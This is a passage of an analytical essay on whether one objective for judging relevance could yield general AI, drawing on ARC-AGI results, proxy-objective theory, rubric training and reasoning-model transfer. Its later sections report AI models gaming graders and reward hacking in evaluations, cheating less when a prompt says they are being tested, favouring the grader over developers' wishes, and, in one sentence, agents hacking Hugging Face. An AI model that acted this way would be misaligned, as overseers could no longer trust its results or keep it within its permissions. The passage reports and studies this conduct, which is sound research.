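V_g is the average reward the agent would actually get from its plan for reaching goal g, and V̂_g is its current estimate of that reward. Suppose the agent has mastered one maze, so both numbers are 0.9, and another maze has no exit, so both are 0. The difference is zero in each case, so neither maze is worth attempting. In a third maze the agent expects 0.2, but a better plan would earn 0.6, so the difference is 0.4 and the agent practises there. As its estimate catches up, the difference shrinks and the agent moves on. Declaring everything rewarding would help it only briefly, because it would soon expect those rewards and the difference would fall to zero.

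This is a serious attempt at the hardest reading of the conjecture, in which the system chooses its own goals. It avoids having to list good goals in advance by scoring how much better than expected the agent could do. But a person still chose that standard as the goal. An agent with this function might learn an enormous range of things, but it would have no reason to prefer curing a disease to juggling if both offered the same improvement. Gershman also wants agents to cover many goals efficiently, but that does not determine which goals are worth achieving.

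### How quickly ARC scores rose

Chollet's paper introduced a test that people can run, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each of its 1,000 tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker gets three tries to apply the rule to a new grid. One task requires counting objects and picking the most common kind, and another requires extending a diagonal line until it bounces off a red obstacle. The rule might depend on colour, shape, size or number, and the test-taker isn't told which, so ARC is partly a test of choosing decision parameters.

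ARC's scoring differs greatly from Chollet's formula. The score is the share of tasks solved, and Chollet acknowledges that it doesn't measure how hard each task is to generalise to. He also hadn't established that success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

Publishing ARC didn't bring quick progress. The test came out in November 2019, and ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that now runs the tests, says ARC pinpointed the arrival of AI reasoning systems in 2024. ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, were effectively saturated by the time The Decoder published *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, which attributes much of this progress to scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model.

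Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster than scores on the original test. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., May 2025) reported a best score of 3.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop et al., 2026) reported a top score of 24% in a public contest with 1,455 teams, and *GPT-5.6 Series* (ARC Prize, July 2026) reported 92.5%. The contest limited computing power, so the three scores aren't a single series, but they show that middling scores came before high ones.

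Chollet and colleagues identify the "refinement loop" as the main theme of the contest year. In this loop, a system proposes a program for a task, then repeatedly checks and improves it. ARC suits this method because every task has a built-in test of whether a candidate program reproduces the example grids. This objective is specific to each task, and writing it down required no general theory of relevance. ARC Prize still thought that AGI would require new ideas.

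ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a different kind of test on 25 March 2026, made up of turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a player uses on each level with a human baseline, so solving a level inefficiently earns only part of the credit.

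The best verified score was 0.51% at launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the last result a "meaningful step change", as quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

A rise from almost nothing to 62.7% in a little over five months is fast, and the conjecture allows a fast jump to take months. But two other models scored in between. A percentage score can also make steady progress look abrupt. If most levels are about equally hard, a modest improvement can let a model pass many of them at once.

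### What the model keeps in view

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passing it the screens and returning its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them (compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning settings.

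| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

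The gap between the two harnesses could be a small-scale example of the conjecture. The model stayed the same, but its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness changed what it kept in view. That would support premise 5, since the model must already have had the other abilities.

But with the Standard harness, the model has to select what to preserve. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning automatically, which leaves the model less to select. So some of the gap probably comes from ordinary memory. A person who remembered yesterday's thinking would also do better than one who had only yesterday's notes, even if both were equally good at judging what matters.

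An earlier experiment by OpenAI has the same ambiguity. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe how the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When they retained the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing a sixth as much output. Compaction involves selection, because a summary leaves things out, but retaining the reasoning mostly involves forgetting less. The 38.3% score is for both changes together.

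With reasoning off, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. Much of that gain must have come from keeping a usable record of the game rather than preserving hidden reasoning. It is still unclear whether the benefit came from condensing the record well or simply from having more of it.

The best evidence for the conjecture in these games comes from a harness that makes the model decide explicitly what is relevant. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this harness, called Schema. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes a program for how those properties change, tests the program against what has happened and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35%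 on the public games, compared with 13.33% for the same model in the official harness. With two Claude models, it reached about 99%.

That is a large gain with no retraining, and it came from people telling the model to decide what mattered before it planned. But Zeng and colleagues reported the scores themselves, and ARC Prize hasn't verified them. They used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Schema also added written programs, testing and planning, any of which could account for much of the gain. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even higher score for Claude Opus 5 in an open-source harness, but that score is also unverified.

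Astra didn't need that much help. Even in the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation for each game. One note recorded the turn, the player's position, the direction the player was facing and that the player was carrying nothing. The model had reduced a screen of 4,096 cells to a few variables that nobody had listed for it. This is evidence against premise 1 as a description of today's best systems, and evidence for the claim in premise 2 that a machine can learn to choose what to consider. It doesn't show which training objective taught Astra to do so.

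ARC Prize also found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human, which fits the idea of a threshold. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. Finding what matters may therefore be close to all-or-nothing within a single game. Across many games, though, the average can still rise gradually, because a slightly better model can understand just a few more of them.

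### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system had this ability, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have a narrow format, their rules never involve chance, and each has a fixed goal to discover, but real problems are often open-ended. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

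Chollet's formula gives another reason for caution, because counting actions measures how much experience a player needs inside the game but not its prior knowledge. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before it plays, and some of that knowledge is bound to help. The formula would count it under priors and lower the model's score. Without a way to measure those priors, nobody can say whether Astra turns its prior knowledge into new skills more efficiently than a person does.

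Newer models have appeared since, but their published results don't yet show how they compare on these games. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists scores for Claude Fable 5.2 on several other benchmarks but none for ARC-AGI-3. On one of those benchmarks, RoboDojo, which involves controlling a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Astra scored 29.8%. Astra's low score shows that a system can get through nearly every unfamiliar game and still lack major abilities. It doesn't show that Astra misjudged what mattered, because moving a robot takes precise control as well as judgment.

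## Objectives that left out something that mattered

Unlike the ARC games, most decisions have no built-in goal, so anyone who wants to train judgment about them has to write a score. That score will probably leave something out. The tenant's spreadsheet in the first section, for example, had no column for noise. This may do no harm when the tenant compares two flats, but a program that uses the spreadsheet to pick the best of 50,000 could easily choose one above a nightclub, because noise lowers the rent and the score counts only the saving.

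This makes premise 3 hard to meet, because an objective function that could train general judgment would have to still capture what matters under much stronger optimisation than one tenant can do with a spreadsheet.

### What happens to the missing attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the problem in a simple model. A person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what the person wants but covers only some of those attributes. The model assumes that the person always prefers more of each attribute, that all the attributes compete for limited resources, and that the machine eventually raises the proxy as high as possible.

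If the machine settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on one that counts, so the state wouldn't be final.

Suppose a hospital has 100 units of effort to divide among four things its patients value, and each is worth the square root of the effort it gets. The best plan is 25 units each, for a total value of 4 × √25 = 20. If a machine maximizes a score that omits one of the four, say kindness, it puts 33.3 units into each of the other three and none into kindness. The total value falls to 3 × √33.3, or about 17.3.

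Losing 13% isn't a catastrophe. If the hospital had started with 10 units on each attribute and 60 units idle, its total would have risen from 12.6 to 17.3, so even the flawed objective would have helped. But the result changes if each attribute is worth the natural logarithm of the effort it gets. Halving the effort on an attribute then lowers the total by the same amount, however little effort is left.

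| Effort left for kindness | Total with square roots | Total with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.0001 | 17.3 | 1.3 |
| Approaching 0 | 17.3 | Falls without limit |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit only under certain conditions. Roughly, any change to the world must become either impossible or bad if taken far enough, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A hospital can run without fresh paint but not without clean water, so the harm depends on which attribute the designer left out.

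An incomplete objective can also look successful for a while. In their example of a content recommendation system, the designers score advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first and then falls, and this happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers score.

The assumptions are strong, since no real system optimises completely and attributes don't always compete. For example, cleaner wards may be both safer and more pleasant. Still, the assumption of strong optimisation is most reasonable for an objective powerful enough to produce general intelligence, which is the kind the conjecture is about.

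### The circle in premise 3

Relevance depends on utility, so a score that trains a system to find what matters has to reflect everything the designer cares about. The designer would therefore have to know what matters before writing the score.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this with the problem of writing contracts. It is impossible or too expensive for businesses to write terms for every possible event, and the paper argues that specifying rewards perfectly is routinely infeasible for similar reasons. Contracts work anyway, partly because the parties can leave gaps for a third party, such as a court, to fill when it has better information. An AI objective would need some equivalent way to fill its gaps.

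However, developers can avoid the circularity wherever they can score the final result, as they did for MuZero. They can also do this in mathematics and programming, where an automatic check can provide the reward. The objection applies mainly to choosing goals and to decisions whose results nobody can check, though a general system would face many such decisions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies that both require some knowledge of what the proxy omits. One is to stop the machine from changing the omitted attributes, which is difficult if nobody has a list of them. The other is to keep revising the proxy. In the square-root example, once kindness is down to 1 unit, another unit of effort spent on it adds 0.41 to the total, while another unit spent elsewhere adds about 0.09. Someone who notices this can put kindness back into the score.

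They prove that such revisions keep improving the outcome if the machine doesn't waste resources and the person always scores the attributes that matter most at that moment. The machine also must not change the world faster than people can react. If training judgment works in the same way, developers would need a long series of corrected objectives, and the speed of correction would limit the speed of progress, which is also a problem for premise 5.

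### Learning the score from people

People can often recognise a good decision even if they couldn't have listed the criteria beforehand. Developers use this ability by asking people to compare pairs of answers, then training a network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores the main system's answers during training, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good.

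But the reward model is still a proxy. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises earlier research in which optimising a reward model first raised and then lowered the score from a "gold" model that stood in for true quality. The content example showed the same pattern.

A reward model can also pick up considerations that nobody intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. It happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them more, OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins far too often. This was harmless and easy to spot, but a preference for confident answers over correct ones would be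 much harder to notice.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that propose limiting optimisation power to reduce the risks from a misspecified objective. Stopping training early reduces the damage, but it also gives up any further ability the training might have produced. A defender of the conjecture therefore needs an objective that developers can keep optimising without causing that damage.

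### Writing the considerations down

A rubric is a checklist for marking an answer. For a medical question, it might include points for naming a likely cause, recommending a test and adding a warning. Another language model, the verifier, checks which items the answer satisfies. Because the rubric lists the decision parameters explicitly, training on rubrics is perhaps the closest current practice to the conjecture's objective function.

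*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. Three stronger models from different companies then rechecked the verifier's marks.

With a weak verifier, much of the apparent progress was false. The team took the points the model had gained since the previous check and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak verifier often gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part requirement or was merely on the right topic. With a strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

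Better grading therefore solves a large part of the problem, but it can't fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Judges from the same group of models who didn't have the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
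| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Training on a list of what mattered made the answers less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or go off topic. After training on these rubrics, the model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

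The evidence for this explanation is correlational, the judges were language models rather than doctors, and the team ran each version of the training only once. But the result is close to what the omitted-attribute theorem would predict, since answers have limited room and the score gave little weight to conciseness or relevance.

A rubric that leaves nothing out can still cause trouble by the way it adds up points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that, in the usual weighted average, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain gives 4 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of six minor details. An answer that has all six details but doesn't mention an ambulance gets 6 out of 10, while one that only tells the patient to call an ambulance gets 4. One alternative is to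 group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group, but someone has to know which criteria belong together.

Researchers are working on other repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. This can't help with a criterion missing from the list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend revising the proxy, while keeping the original rubric's intended requirements. *RubricArmor* looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. All three are sensible ways to improve an objective, but they start from somebody's first attempt to say what matters.

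### Working backwards from behaviour

A system could instead watch what people do and infer what they value. If rent and travel are all that matter, a tenant who pays an extra 150 a month to save 20 hours of travel must value an hour at at least 7.5. That rules out a value of 5 but fits 8 and 80 equally well. If both flats are quiet, the choice also doesn't show how much the tenant minds noise.

More choices would narrow the range, and a system could speed this up by asking the most informative questions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists this method, active learning, among the existing approaches to learning rewards. In principle, it is the most promising way out of the circle, because the designer doesn't need to supply a list or a score. But the system has to decide which features of people's behaviour to pay attention to, which is the skill it was supposed to learn from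 the objective.

People also spend most of their time on means rather than ends, and an observer can confuse the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how much damage a small confusion can do. Suppose finishing a house is worth 100 points, but a builder must then wait about 100 days for the next job, so building houses earns about 1 point a day on average. Someone who has watched builders buy bricks might write a score that also gives 5 points for each day spent buying them. A machine that maximises this score over the long run will buy bricks forever and never finish a house.

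The paper's result is a proof about a specially constructed example, so we can't infer from it how often learned objectives go wrong like this. But it undermines the hope that a nearly correct objective will always produce nearly correct behaviour. Bricks matter to a builder, so a system that learned to consider them would have learned something true, but the mistake was to value them for their own sake.

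### Cheating by current models

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy objective without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. It is now common enough to interfere with measurements of AI systems' capabilities. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

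If METR counts the cheating as failure, which is its standard method, Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It doubts that Sol is much more capable than other leading models, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

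The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Someone who saw only the highest might have announced a fast jump. A sudden rise in a score is weak evidence of a sudden rise in ability unless someone has checked how the system got the score.

The problem also affects more than scores. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

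Some newer models seem to cheat much less. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI credits improvements throughout training, including in how it grades the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

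Such low rates are good news, but they depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that its rate was 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. On a third benchmark, still in development, the rate was about 30%, according to *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026).

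The same post gives a reason to be cautious about low cheating rates in general. In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. But if the effect is real, a developer could mistake a model that recognises tests for one that has learned to do the task honestly.

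Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, though they do cheat in more sophisticated ways. He also reports that reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents become too capable for the tools that check their work, so checking code, rather than writing it, could become the bottleneck. This matters for the conjecture because an objective that works for a weak system can fail as the system improves, and a fast jump would leave developers little time to replace it.

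### Understanding what people want without pursuing it

A defender of the conjecture can reply that all this is about safety rather than capability. A system may understand what people want even though its training taught it to pursue something else.

Some evidence supports this. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained OpenAI's o3 model on information about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading system rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and did so more as training went on. Models have also cheated while mentioning in their written reasoning that they had been told not to, so ignorance of what people want doesn't explain the cheating.

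Cheating can even be evidence for premise 2. A model that finds a flaw in its grading has worked out which of the many details in its environment affects its score. This takes good judgment about relevance, though the model applies it to the wrong goal. A system with this ability might be general and very capable, and therefore more dangerous.

But an omission can also make a system less capable. Rogero gives the example of a model that researchers trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The model learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, which was enough to score well in training, but it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Its training had never required it to distinguish a sick lung from a hospital with many sick patients, so it hadn't learned to do so.

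The two cases differ in where the understanding came from. A language model has already learned a great deal about what people want by predicting human text, so a flawed objective added later may redirect that knowledge without destroying it. The scan model depended much more on its flawed score to learn what mattered. Premise 3 is closer to the scan model's case, because it requires the new objective to teach judgment that existing systems lack. The defender is right that a bad objective mainly makes a language model less safe when the model already knows the relevant considerations, but a bad objective can also stop a model from learning considerations it doesn't yet know.

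## Reasoning training and how far its gains carry

Automatic checks in mathematics and programming avoid most of this trouble. Developers call them verifiable rewards, and now use them heavily to train language models to reason at length before answering. These "reasoning models" are the best available test of premise 4, that the skill works in every domain once a system has it. If practice at mathematics taught a model to work out what matters, the model should also improve at medicine, law and filing expenses.

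### Sixteen attempts at one problem

Suppose a printer cost 240 three years ago, holds 500 sheets and prints 12 pages a minute. How long does it take to print 180 pages? The answer is 15 minutes, and the price, age and capacity are irrelevant.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents how to train a model on problems with checkable answers. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, each with its own reasoning. In this case, a program would give 1 point to every answer that ends in 15 and 0 to the others. (DeepSeek also gave points for a tidy format.) The training method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

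A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, std(r) is the standard deviation of the 16 scores, and A_i is the answer's advantage. If four answers are right, each gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training adjusts the network to make the words in the right answers slightly more likely and the words in the wrong ones slightly less likely. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

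DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, using 32 problems at each step and about 16 answers per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek hadn't rewarded either habit directly.

The same arithmetic explains how a model can learn what matters without anyone scoring relevance. Suppose it checks its work in half its attempts, and checking raises its chance of a right answer from 20% to 40%. Attempts with a check then have an average advantage of about +0.22 and attempts without one about −0.22, so training makes checking more common. A habit that makes no difference, such as restating the question, has an average advantage of zero. Dividing by the printer's price nearly always gives a wrong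 answer, so the model learns to leave the price out. As with the lender's missed bill, a consideration gains weight only if using it improves the result.

Problems like this teach a model to ignore irrelevant information, but they give it much less practice at noticing what information is missing.

One of the gains in DeepSeek's run was sudden. Accuracy and answer length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). The objective stayed the same, and the model just had room for longer answers.

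### From mathematics to other subjects

Verifiable rewards alone didn't produce a good all-round assistant. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, had only this kind of training, and it was limited at writing and at answering questions on open topics. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. To produce R1, DeepSeek added examples for the model to imitate and reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

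Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, measured the transfer more carefully. They tested over 20 published models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics hadn't carried their gains to other domains. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with correct answers as the reward. The table gives average scores in per cent.

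| Tests | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other language tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

That supports premise 4, since a model that practised only mathematics improved in all three groups. But the gains were uneven. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from a single planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The copy that learned by imitation gained even more on that test, so some of the rise may come from learning to lay out an answer properly. Reinforcement learning on mathematics added 15.1 points in graduate-level science and 10.9 in programming. It added only 2.6 on a test of medical questions, where better reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and 0.8 at following instructions.

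Huan and colleagues also compared which words each method made more likely. Reinforcement learning mainly affected logical words such as "But" and "So", which are useful in any subject, while imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations less. Its advantage on ordinary language tasks may therefore come largely from doing less damage to the model's existing abilities.

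Gains from learning the answer format can easily be mistaken for transfer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical claims and then tested them on MATH-500, a set of general mathematics problems. The original model scored 13%, the model trained by imitation 55%, and the models that then had reinforcement learning 65%. The original model scored so badly largely because it didn't put its answers in the required form, which the imitation stage taught it to do. The paper therefore credits the transfer to the reinforcement stage, which added 10 points, and even this transfer was only from one kind of mathematics to another.

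Transfer also depends on the training domain and the test domain. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared models trained in mathematics, programming, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases. For each of the 12 pairings of a training domain with a different test domain, it calculated a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound was higher than the original model's in nine pairings. Training in mathematics raised the bound in all three other domains, including by 25.9 points in general reasoning. SQL was the most isolated domain. Models trained in other domains had bounds of at most 13% on SQL, and training on SQL slightly lowered the bound for mathematics. Bounds are more conservative than measured scores, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. If the models had learned a single skill that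 worked in every domain, the pattern should have been more even.

The biggest problem for premise 4 comes from questions with no checkable answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the questions a model practises on from the method that scores its answers. Models that practised on chat questions, with a reward model as the judge, improved at mathematics and programming almost as much as models that practised on mathematics with verifiable rewards from automatic checks. But automatic checks improved open-ended answers only up to a plateau, whichever questions the models practised on. Further progress required a reward model, and gains were larger when the practice questions were more open-ended.

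These were small models answering without extended reasoning, so larger ones might behave differently. But the result suggests that judging an open-ended answer is a partly separate skill. People most need help deciding what matters when a question is open-ended.

### Did the model already have the ability?

Surprisingly, training a model on chat improves its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics. One explanation is that the model could already do the mathematics, and the training only made it more reliable.

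Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its single-attempt success rate to 60%, the model has become more reliable at finding a solution it could already find before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that current training of this kind works within the limits of the original model and doesn't produce fundamentally new patterns of reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a small example. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the original model also solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. Much of what the model learned from short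 training was formatting, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a curriculum, which controls the sequence of problems, can take a model past the limits of the original. It attributes those limits to the choice of training problems, because a model can't learn from a problem it never solves. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, with a 1% chance of success on each, all of them fail 85% of the time.

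Pass@k also overstates the original model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would have about a 63% chance of including the right answer to any one problem. A model that is right once in 20 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Making it reliable is a gain in ability for most purposes, even if none of the reasoning is new.

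The view that training only brings out existing ability gives the conjecture some support, because it fits premise 5, that the other components of general intelligence already exist and only one is missing. DeepSeek's original model apparently had considerable mathematical ability that it rarely used, and a single training run with a very simple objective brought it out. But on this view, the gains stop once training has brought out all the hidden ability. A jump to general intelligence would require similar hidden ability in every domain, including those that people seldom write about.

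### One score for many abilities

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into one score for each model. A single score can be informative because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others.

The simplest statistical description of this pattern uses one common factor:

score = λF + e

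F is the model's general level, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and e is everything specific to that model on that benchmark. Suppose F and all the scores are standardized and λ is 0.9 for every benchmark. F then accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in each benchmark, and scores on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.81.

F may not be a single skill, such as judging relevance. Suppose a developer triples its budget with each new model and spends the money on separate training data for mathematics, law and medicine. All three scores will rise from one model to the next, and one factor will explain nearly all the variation, even if the mathematics data never helped with law. To show transfer, researchers have to change the training in one domain and keep everything else the same, as Huan and colleagues did.

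The index is more useful for measuring pace. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that reasoning training contributed, but the best models differ from their predecessors in many ways, so the timing can't show how much of the acceleration came from reasoning training.

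DeepSeek's models provide a cleaner comparison. V3 scored 133.1 on the index, and R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model and released less than a month later, scored 139.7. The difference of 6.6 points equals about 13 months of progress at the rate for models without reasoning training. At the extremes of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the difference could be as small as 2 points or as large as 12.

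This may be the closest that events have come to the conjecture's prediction. A simple new objective, applied to an existing model, improved a broad measure of ability within weeks. But the improvement equaled only about one year of earlier progress, much less than the jumps of more than ten years that AI Impacts found to be rare in other technologies. Progress after the jump was faster than before it.

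### Work that lags behind

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time horizon, introduced in the previous section for software tasks, to other domains. It estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, science questions and mathematics contests, with doubling times of two to six months. For computer use (operating ordinary programs and websites), horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use is almost two years behind.

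Self-driving improved more slowly. The time horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for models on mock AIME tests. At those rates, horizons grow 2.3-fold in two years for driving and 256-fold for mathematics, so the gap widens. METR warns that computer use was its only example of a domain with short horizons, so it couldn't say whether such domains generally catch up or stagnate.

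Models have since caught up on the older tests of computer use. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of short jobs that mostly involve one or two programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, replaced those jobs with 108 longer ones, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. The same model completed 20.6% of the longer jobs.

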